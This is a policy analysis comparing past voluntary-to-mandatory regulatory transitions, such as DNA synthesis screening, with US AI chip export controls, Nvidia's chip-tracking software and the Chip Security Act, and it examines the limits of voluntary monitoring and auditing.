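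By 2009 suppliers were arguing about how thorough the checks should be. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest, proposed a quick automated search against a fixed list, with no human review. Critics thought it weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. In November, both joined three other suppliers in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol had five main steps:

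1. Compare every order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and have an expert review any match.
2. Check the customer's identity, and for dangerous sequences ask about the intended use.
3. Keep records for eight years.
4. Refuse suspicious orders and report them.
5. Comply with existing laws on exports and dangerous organisms.

The US government published draft guidance eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, and a final version in October 2010. The consortium said the draft largely matched its own rules. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the guidance was the first national guidance of its kind in the world. Some in the industry complained that it was less strict than the rules companies had already adopted.

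Progress then slowed. A 2015 review found that most suppliers were complying voluntarily, but still recommended that the government make screening a condition of research funding. Officials began to revise the guidance in 2018, let the work lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished in October 2023. These later delays came mostly from within the government, although the working group's choice in 2007 is some evidence that the industry's voluntary compliance reduced the urgency.

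President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made screening a condition of federal funding. Under the framework that followed in 2024, federally funded researchers would have to use suppliers who declared that they complied. The order also asked NIST, the US standards agency, and the Department of Homeland Security to produce the technical specifications and stress tests for checking those declarations. Neither agency had done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The funding condition was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed without a visible result.

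The new U.S. DNA screening policy finally came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, approved suppliers must run every order of at least 50 units through screening software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

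Much of the 2026 policy resembles the industry's 2009 protocol. It in effect returns to the original requirement to keep records for eight years, up from three under the 2024 framework. The voluntary years also produced free screening software and much experience with false alarms, but no independent testing. In June 2025, a research consortium urged the government to require suppliers to pass an outside assessment (Mackelprang, 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*), and NIST now has to build one. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

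### The DNA suppliers that stayed outside

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders but smaller ones were inconsistent. The large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke joined the IGSC, so being foreign did not by itself keep a company out. Cost seems to have mattered more. Synthetic DNA has become much cheaper while expert review has not, so checks have taken up a growing share of the price. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a supplier, calls the voluntary system "largely an honor system" and warns that companies that skip screening may win the order.

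No public register of DNA orders exists, so nobody can say exactly how much business goes to suppliers that don't screen. Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, aims to have more than 80% of suppliers checking both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). This target suggests that screening was still far from universal 17 years after the protocol.

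The 2026 policy leaves part of this gap open because it applies only to buyers with federal research money. A company like the one The Guardian invented could legally buy today from a supplier that has never applied for approval. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring all suppliers to screen orders and customers. A Senate bill introduced in January, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to impose that requirement, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. The EU is considering its own mandate, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to pass in 2027.

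Many of the screening companies now want screening required by law. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). We would expect this of companies that already pay for screening and want their competitors to pay too. But they had been screening for well over a decade before Washington acted, so their cooperation was probably not enough on its own. Mehta and Hopkins list industry support as one of several causes of the recent momentum, along with the pandemic, fear that AI will help people make biological weapons, and bipartisan agreement on national security. They count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years after 2022.

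### The three cases side by side

| | European cars | Chemical plants in the US | Synthetic DNA in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary phase | Pledge of March 1998 | Trial inspections from about 1989 | Protocol of November 2009 |
| Time to a law | 11 years, to April 2009 | 9 years, to the act of October 1998 | No general law after 17 years, but a funding condition since November 2026 |
| Law to detailed rule | Up to about 2 years, with some technical rules only in 2011 | 14 months | NIST still has to write standards for the 2026 policy |
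| Building the means | Mostly done, because official monitoring had run since 2000 | Companies had been preparing since at least 1993 | Software exists, but NIST has to verify it |
| Working enforcement | First binding targets in 2012 | First inspections in May 2000 | October 2027 at the earliest, for federally funded buyers |
| What the rules used | Emissions data and the laboratory test | Managed access and lighter checks for ordinary plants | Order and customer checks, eight-year records |
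| What was missing | Targets for each company, and a realistic test | Legal power to enter private plants | Independent testing, and coverage of smaller suppliers |
| What brought the rules about | A visibly missed target and climate politics | War, the end of the Cold War, then a treaty obligation | The pandemic, fear of AI and support from suppliers |

Cars took about 14 years to go from the first voluntary step to enforcement, chemical plants took about 11, and DNA will take at least 18. The average is a little over 14 years, but it doesn't show whether cooperation sped up enforcement, because nobody knows how long each industry would have taken without it. The studies of pollution programmes could compare companies that joined with companies that didn't, but these three cases offer no such comparison. The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice. For example, counting chemical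 weapons from the American draft of 1984 would give 16 years instead of 11. With only three cases, one unusual history could also change the average a lot.

The histories are better evidence about how the parts of enforcement relate to each other. In all three, working methods carried over into binding rules, sometimes including the number of years companies keep records. But legal authority took much longer to obtain than technical preparation took to complete, and it mostly came for reasons unrelated to how well the voluntary scheme had worked. The carmakers' pledge is the exception, since its failure was a reason to legislate. Voters and officials could see that failure because governments, not companies, collected the data.

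### How similar are AI chips?

Nvidia can impose a tracking method on most of the chip market by itself, whereas the DNA suppliers had to negotiate a common protocol and the carmakers needed three associations. But further down the supply chain, the chip market is more like the DNA market, with many small resellers and cloud providers that can profit by asking customers fewer questions. Chips also lack the car market's most useful feature, government registration. The EU could count emissions without trusting ACEA because every new car sold to the public is registered, but no authority registers a server when it arrives in Malaysia.

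AI chips also change faster, with a new generation every two years, so a wait as long as the one for the European car law would span more than five generations. DNA screening shows how technical change can undermine a rule. The 2010 guidance was designed to catch dangerous stretches at least 200 units long, so it would have missed the fragment that The Guardian bought. The 2026 policy starts at 50 units, but Monrad and colleagues report that researchers can now assemble whole genomes from short pieces, so checks on gene-length orders are no longer enough on their own. Desktop DNA printers bypass the suppliers altogether, and the policy mostly covers new machines. This gives lawmakers another reason to specify the result a chip location check must achieve and leave the method open.

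The chemical inspections are the closest match on secrecy. Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their recipes, much as cloud companies fear that inspectors will learn what their customers are training. Testing a sample only for listed chemicals is very similar to checking only whether a chip is within 1,000 km of a landmark. Negotiators reached that kind of compromise partly by trying inspections at real sites, which is a good argument for running location trials at real data centres now. However, most of the companies in the chemical trials had only commercial secrets to hide. The buyers who matter most for chip tracking would be hiding the chips themselves, and they won't volunteer for a trial.

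The analogies are weakest on foreign rivals. The EU could apply its car rules to Japanese and Korean imports because those companies wanted to sell to Europeans. American buyers account for about 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that this lets US rules influence suppliers everywhere. The chemical weapons treaty offered members the right to inspect one another. With chips, the United States is mainly the seller, and the country it wants to keep them from has not agreed to anything. Foreign DNA suppliers may lose their American customers if they refuse to screen, but a buyer that won't let Nvidia track its chips can look for untracked ones from a smuggler or, if it can accept less capable hardware, buy from Huawei.

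## How much of what the new US rules require was already in place?

The United States now restricts the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law on tracking exported chips. Companies already had many of the records and some of the software needed to comply with both. They knew much less about who was behind their customers. Some of the checks they ran also weren't really voluntary, because earlier US rules had pushed companies to run them.

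### What became of the earlier proposals

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on the largest AI models and computing clusters. The reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, so they needed no vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

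The January 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers would also have required American providers to report any foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based partly on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office. The Commerce Department didn't finish this rule under Biden either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's much broader *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also gave companies that rent out computing power a new warning sign to look for in their customers. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

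Parts of the abandoned rule came back as licence conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made approval of some chip sales to China depend partly on the exporter's know-your-customer checks. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026), the administration was by then applying many of the abandoned rule's customer checks case by case. In mid-2026, after new BIS guidance, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers. An exporter with good ownership records by November 2026 may therefore have kept them to get licences.

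### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

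"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips that the companies can use. BIS already used TPP to decide which chips need a licence. For a single chip:

TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × length of each number in bits

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the limit of 12,000,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750 for either the H100 or the H200. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would be enough.

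To do this calculation, a provider only needs to know which chips a customer can use and how many, and its invoices already show both. It doesn't need to know utilisation, because TPP is based on peak speed. The number format makes almost no difference, because an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but they are half as long.

The new limit is low enough that 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power as the new limit without a licence. Nvidia's own 51% demand would have allowed a data centre with 20,000 H100s to rent Chinese companies about 13 times the new limit.

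Nvidia may have chosen 51% because of existing law. In the new rule, BIS says that a licence was already required when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with over 50% of its compute. Nvidia's earlier demand set almost the same threshold. If Nvidia was following its lawyers' reading of existing law, the demand was less voluntary than it looked.

### Checks on the customer's customers

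An exporter can't avoid the rule by asking no questions. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS expects it to obtain and keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether owners in restricted countries directly or indirectly control any of the customers. The exporter also has to warn the data centre that switching to a restricted use later will need authorisation. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS will presume the exporter knows of a prohibited use if the data centre won't provide enough information.

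Suppliers and operators must also check beyond their direct customer. Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for a firm in Beijing. The data centre's invoice names only the Singapore company, but the rule covers the arrangement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information they now need. Companies had prepared less for this part of the rule than for counting chips.

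Operators also have to add up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a single system. So a provider couldn't stay under the limit by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two such sites.

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by then, so a backlog at BIS could hurt even an operator that applied on the first day. Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to fix any problems before the deadline. WilmerHale points out one such problem, which is that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition from which these licences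 would exempt a data centre.

WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders want to put in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, also has provisions on remote access, according to Eastland. Passing that act might settle the question.

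The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. US controls previously covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. A supplier that shipped servers on Monday 30 November had to report them by Tuesday 1 December. Its sales system would already have recorded the product, quantity and date, but perhaps not the ultimate parent of every company involved.

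### What the Chip Security Act would require

As of early December, the latest public text of the Chip Security Act was the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman quotes its main provisions. Comparing the March version with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft that marks its changes to the original bill, shows how the duties developed.

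| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first security requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably show whether the chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable |
| When a company must report to BIS | When it has credible information about diversion or tampering | When a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering |
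| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| What follows the assessment | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate, within two more years | Commerce may require them, within two more years |

The July 2025 draft lists the mechanisms that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination
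- periodic certification by an American company that it still securely controls all of its chips
- location checks that time a chip's reply to a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce decides can establish a location with significant confidence

The March text keeps a similar choice. Commerce would decide which mechanism to require, so the law could begin with inspections alone and no tracking software. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving smugglers time to bring chips back or set up dummies before inspectors arrive.

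The March text has later deadlines than the original bill, which makes it weaker, but its reporting duty is much stronger. Suppose an exporter has sent 10,000 chips to Malaysia and 1,000 of them stop responding. Under the original bill, the exporter might have had nothing to report, because it had no credible information about where those chips were. Under the March text, it would have to tell BIS that the chips had stopped responding, after a reasonable time to check and repair the equipment. That would make a chip's silence much less ambiguous than it is in an optional scheme.

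The bill also became narrower in one respect. The July draft appears to drop ways to verify what a chip is working on, and ways to change how a stolen chip functions, from the assessment of stronger mechanisms. It adds that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or location-tracking hardware, but this doesn't bar Commerce from requiring them under its other powers.

### Where the bill stood in early December

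In July, Chow reported on the move to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only passed in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

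On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to approve including the three measures in the final defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the bill nor voted on it. Eastland's sources expected the text within days and said that the three measures had changed very little.

The Chip Security Act seems likely to become law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump wants its military spending too much to veto it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. That estimate appeared on the day of Scott's approval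 and is probably now too low. Still, in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

### How "feasible and appropriate" ties the law to existing tools

Under the March text, Commerce would have up to a year to impose the first requirement, but would have to judge each technique by whether it was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

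If the president signs the bill on 20 December 2026, Nvidia will by then have offered Fleet Intelligence to all its data-centre customers for seven months and told foreign neoclouds that they must run it. The industry could hardly argue that inventory software, or attestation on Blackwell chips, was infeasible. It could more easily challenge a delay-based location check, because Nvidia has published little about how accurate its version is. Protection against physical tampering needs new chip designs, so it would have to wait for the later stage, which covers stronger mechanisms.

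If nobody had built anything, Commerce could still have required audits and inventories. It could also have argued that research demonstrations made delay checks feasible, since the text doesn't require a technique to already be in commercial use. But it would have had to defend that view, possibly in court, without a working product as evidence. Once the bill passes, a company could repeat the infeasibility claim in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) to argue that Commerce had asked for more than the law allows.

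This is the clearest way voluntary work could affect what a US tracking law can first require, but it also gives companies a reason to hold back. If a chip maker had a stricter location check almost ready in November 2026 and released it before the bill passed, Commerce could require it in 2027. If the company waited until January, it could claim that the check wasn't feasible on the relevant date. There is no evidence that any company has delayed a release for this reason, and Nvidia made its tracking requirement public just before the expected vote.

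The drafters probably didn't have Fleet Intelligence in mind when they wrote the phrase, because it was already in the July 2025 draft, five months before Nvidia confirmed that it had location software. It isn't known whether the phrase is still in the bill. It probably is, given the "minimal changes", but even a small edit could matter, because without the reference to the date of enactment, Commerce could require anything that became feasible by its own deadline.

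### What companies had ready, and what is missing

| Duty | What existed beforehand | What remains to be built |
|---|---|---|
| Count the compute that restricted companies rent (rule) | Providers' records of chips and customers | A way to add up linked sites and indirect customers |
| Find out who owns the customers (rule) | Some identity and credit checks, Nvidia's 51% demand, and checks under earlier licence conditions | Checks on customers' customers, and contracts that allow them |
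| Keep records of a data centre's checks (rule) | Sales records, with little sign of a common format for KYC | A standard file that exporters can request and BIS can read |
| Report exempt shipments monthly (rule) | Product, quantity and date in sales systems | Information on parent companies, and staff at BIS to use the reports |
| License existing services within 90 days (rule) | Nothing that a company could do voluntarily in place of a licence | Applications, and enough officials to decide them in time |
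| Secure every exported chip (bill) | Fleet Intelligence, attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, some site visits | Cover for older chips, other makers' chips and isolated data centres |
| Report chips that fail a check (bill) | Fleet Intelligence's inventory and attestation results | A definition of failure, a reporting channel and investigators |
| Keep a government record of exported chips (bill, optional) | Nvidia's serial numbers and operators' inventories | A registry that follows resales |

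Companies were best prepared for duties similar to work they already did for business reasons. Cloud providers had to count chips to bill customers, and data centres used Fleet Intelligence to find failing parts. Companies were less prepared to trace a customer's owners or a chip's later buyers, because a seller can get paid without knowing either.

Other governments may supply some of the missing information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If Malaysia shared those disclosures, BIS could compare the import figures with American export records.

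Companies can't build Commerce's side of the system. BIS needs licensing officers who can judge a cloud contract, engineers who understand a failed location check, and a database that matches serial numbers to sales. If the Act covered a million exported chips, and each month 0.1% of them failed a check for reasons nobody could explain or fix, BIS would receive 1,000 reports a month. It would need 200 investigators if each could close five a month. There could be far fewer cases, because chips in one building often fail together. But Avellar and Grunewald already doubted that BIS had the money for its existing work, and the new rule adds licence applications for five countries.

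BIS may also take longer to explain the rule because other officials wrote it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

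### The dates so far

| Interval | Remote-access rule | Chip Security Act, if signed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a law | None, if BIS is right that existing law gives it the power | About 19 months from the bill's introduction |
| Law to detailed rule | Three years from the October 2023 rule that BIS says already covered rentals | Up to one year, until December 2027 |
| Building the means of compliance | No delay for new shipments, 90 days for existing services | Partly done, and the rest can overlap with writing the rule |
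| Time to working enforcement | After 17 February 2027 for existing services | Probably 2028, unless Commerce acts before its deadline |

Stronger mechanisms under the Act could come as late as December 2030, after a two-year assessment and another two years to impose them.

The remote-access rule took effect three days after its release. Voluntary work can't explain much of that speed, since the checks on indirect customers were the least developed of all. BIS could act quickly because it claimed it already had the power and issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. The scandal may well have determined when the rule came out, but National Law Review describes the rule as long-awaited, so officials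 had probably been working on it for some time.

Nvidia's software also did not lead Congress to shorten the tracking deadline. The July 2025 draft had already lengthened it from 180 days to a year, and the committee kept the one-year limit in March 2026, even though Nvidia had confirmed its location feature by then. Legislators may have wanted to give AMD and smaller exporters time, and Commerce can act before the deadline. If Commerce issues its requirement by the summer of 2027 and bases it on methods that Nvidia's customers already use, that would be much better evidence that the early work saved time.

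There is no comparable case in which companies did nothing in advance. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, is a single case, and Nvidia released its software before any vote on the final text. No other country has passed a similar law for an industry that hadn't already started tracking. Companies did less voluntary preparation for the remote-access rule, but that rule regulates rentals and relies on older legal powers, so a difference in speed between it and the Act could have several causes.

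A narrower comparison may become possible between two generations of Nvidia chips. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation on Blackwell chips but not on the older Hopper ones, and the Act would cover exports of both. If operators can prove the location of their Blackwell chips months before they can do so for Hopper, Nvidia's work before the law probably saved some development time. The test would be imperfect because older chips might have taken longer anyway, and it wouldn't show whether the same software delayed the law.

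## Why can voluntary monitoring not verify everyone?

No law yet requires operators to report where their chips are, so Nvidia's tracking scheme mostly covers operators that agreed to join. These operators hold a very small share of the world's AI compute. Covering a larger share would help, but less than one might expect, because operators with something to hide will be the last to join.

### About half a percent of the world's compute

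Fleet Intelligence covered 100,000 or more GPUs in November 2026. Calculating what share of AI chips in use this represents requires an estimate of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. It assumes a lag of three to six months between sale and operation, and so estimates that 12 to 16 million of these were running.

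Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, and the total grew 2.6-fold over the next year, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of a later Epoch analysis. That makes about 31 million by mid-2026. Given the lag between sale and use, this is also a reasonable guess at how many were running when Nvidia made its announcement five months later.

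Nvidia hasn't said which models its tool covers. If all 100,000 GPUs are H100s, they make up 0.3% of the world's compute. If they are all B200s, each with about 2.5 times the compute of an H100, the share is 0.8%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Applying that margin to the world total widens the range to between 0.2% and 1.2%. The 2% figure, which used January's total and counted each GPU as three H100s, was therefore a high estimate.

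These estimates can change a lot. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, a correction eleven times the size of Nvidia's whole scheme. Even so, coverage could reach 10% only if the world had less than a tenth of the compute that Epoch estimates.

The share also depends on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 9.5 million Nvidia chips sold between 2022 and October 2025. The chips most relevant to smuggling are those outside the United States and China. Customs records in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% elsewhere.

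| Compared with | Size | Share that Nvidia's tool covers |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in use, late 2026 | About 31 million H100-equivalents | 0.3–0.8% |
| Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to October 2025 | About 9.5 million chips | 1.1%, and less after another year of sales |
| AI compute outside the US and China | About 5.6 million H100-equivalents | At most 2–5% |

The last figure assumes that every enrolled GPU is in one of those other countries, but some probably aren't. The American cloud company Lambda was among the tool's first users, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*.

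Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds should raise the number of enrolled GPUs, but the world's stock is growing too. If that stock grows 2.6-fold again, Nvidia will have to enrol another 160,000 similar GPUs within a year to keep the same share.

### What a refusal reveals

Low coverage would matter less if refusing to join were itself a good reason for suspicion. Suppose there are 10,000 operators, of which 1%, or 100, divert chips, and none of those 100 enrols. The chance that an unenrolled operator is a diverter is then:

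chance = diverters ÷ (diverters + honest operators who stay out)

| Honest operators who enrol | Honest operators who stay out | Chance that an unenrolled operator is a diverter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 1% |
| 10% | 8,910 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2% |
| 90% | 990 | 9% |
| 95% | 495 | 17% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |

Refusing to enrol is informative only when nearly every honest operator takes part. With 10% enrolment, an operator that stays out is barely more suspicious than one picked at random, and even at 95%, five out of six operators that refuse are honest. The rarer diversion is, the higher participation must be. If only one operator in 1,000 diverts chips, an operator that refuses has a 9% chance of being a diverter at 99% enrolment, and a 50% chance at 99.9%.

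A voluntary scheme is unlikely to enrol nearly every operator, because some honest operators have reasons to stay out. Some run isolated military sites, some use chips that the software can't attest, and some don't want to send data to an American company. If 5% of honest operators stay out for such reasons, enrolment among honest operators can't rise above 95%. A mandate could set separate rules for them, such as on-site audits for isolated data centres.

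Incentives to enrol don't sway every buyer. Nvidia reportedly made enrolment a condition of official partner status for Southeast Asian cloud companies before it announced the requirement for neoclouds. According to Tom's Hardware, partner status brings a public endorsement and preferred access to chips. These benefits are valuable to a company that plans to buy from Nvidia for years, but a shell company that buys once through a reseller can do without them.

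Some diverters might also enrol as cover, installing the software on the machines they keep and leaving it off the ones they plan to ship to China. If half of the 100 diverters did this while 99% of honest operators enrolled, the chance that an unenrolled operator was a diverter would fall from 50% to 34%. The other 50 diverters would be among the 9,851 enrolled operators, where investigators would be less likely to look. A scheme therefore has to count chips as well as companies, which requires a registry.

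### Chips and data centres outside the scheme

Of the 9.5 million Nvidia chips in the Epoch estimates, about 1 million are A100s and A800s, which predate the generations that Fleet Intelligence supports. Another 6 million or so are Hopper chips, which the tool can monitor but not attest. The remaining 2.5 million or so are Blackwell chips, so Nvidia's service couldn't verify the identity of nearly three-quarters of the total.

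This gap will shrink as operators replace old chips. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips already provided half of the world's peak compute, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. But many smuggled chips are older models. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. That is about as many chips as Nvidia's scheme now covers.

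A larger gap is that the scheme leaves out other makers' chips. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, eight times the number of GPUs in Nvidia's scheme. Until recently Google held almost all TPUs, but outside customers such as Anthropic were due to start buying them in 2026. Huawei sold roughly 1.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025, and it has no reason to join an American scheme.

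The companies with the most compute also face the least outside checking. According to Epoch AI, the five big US owners increased their share of the world's compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Nvidia's requirement doesn't apply to them. Google and Meta would still be reporting on their own training runs, even though smuggling from their American data centres may be a small risk.

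Even perfect location data would reveal little about who is using a chip. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. No chip had to move, so a location check would give the same result before and after the deal, even though a different AI developer now has use of the data centre.

Developers can also split their work among cloud providers. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for one model and divided it equally among three providers, each would correctly report 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and none would see that the total had passed 10^26. To add up the figures, providers would have to share customer records, which confidentiality clauses and competition law make difficult.

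Splitting a single training run between distant sites is harder but becoming easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training such a model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold, so the technique is still far from being able to hide a leading model.

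Power meters can't establish what chips are doing either. They can show that a data centre is running a heavy workload, but a climate simulation can use power in much the same way as AI training. The same paper found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

Because of these gaps, nobody outside China knows how much compute Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two independent methods, but claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Its main unknowns on the supply side are smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A voluntary scheme is poorly suited to measuring either, because the people with the figures have good reasons not to share them.

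### Who checks the data

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that shows with high confidence whether someone has violated export controls. Fleet Intelligence produces useful information, but Nvidia controls most of the steps and the customer runs the rest. According to ServerNews, Nvidia issues the certificates behind each chip's key, runs the attestation service and stores the results in its own cloud.

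There is no evidence that Nvidia has ever altered a result, but it profits from sales that it would have to report as suspicious. A regulator also can't find an error like the one in Nvidia's Megaspeed disclosures by rechecking the company's own figures.

AI developers' reports have a similar weakness. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for their compute, and none has established an independent technical way to check them.

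Independent access would give an auditor a second set of records and, more importantly, the right to choose what to check. If an operator claims to have 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, an auditor who picks 60 serial numbers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the operator picks the 60, the auditor will find nothing wrong. If only 100 chips are missing, the auditor needs to sample about 300 for the same chance, still only 3% of the total. An outside check can therefore take fairly little work, provided the auditor has a reliable list to draw from.

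An operator might deceive an auditor by leaving machines off the inventory, presenting substitute machines, tampering with reports or hiding the real customer. Each of these tends to leave a discrepancy in other evidence, such as customs data, power bills, payments or a former employee's account. An auditor with several sources is therefore much harder to fool than one who relies only on the operator.

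BIS or the exporter could carry out the checks, as could an outside auditor once an accreditation system exists. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with delay checks and using inspections when something looks wrong. Auditors could also ask for a live video tour, which costs less than a visit but is easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate convincing video.

Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-level scale for how thoroughly auditors check AI companies. The top level, which they consider not yet feasible, includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. A voluntary scheme could reach a much lower level now by letting an outside auditor draw the random sample and publish the result.

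### Twenty ways to govern chips through hardware

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Samar Ansari, University of Chester, April 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose, with seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates how close each is to being usable. Some mechanisms get two ratings because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
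|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, but no basic research | KYC checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
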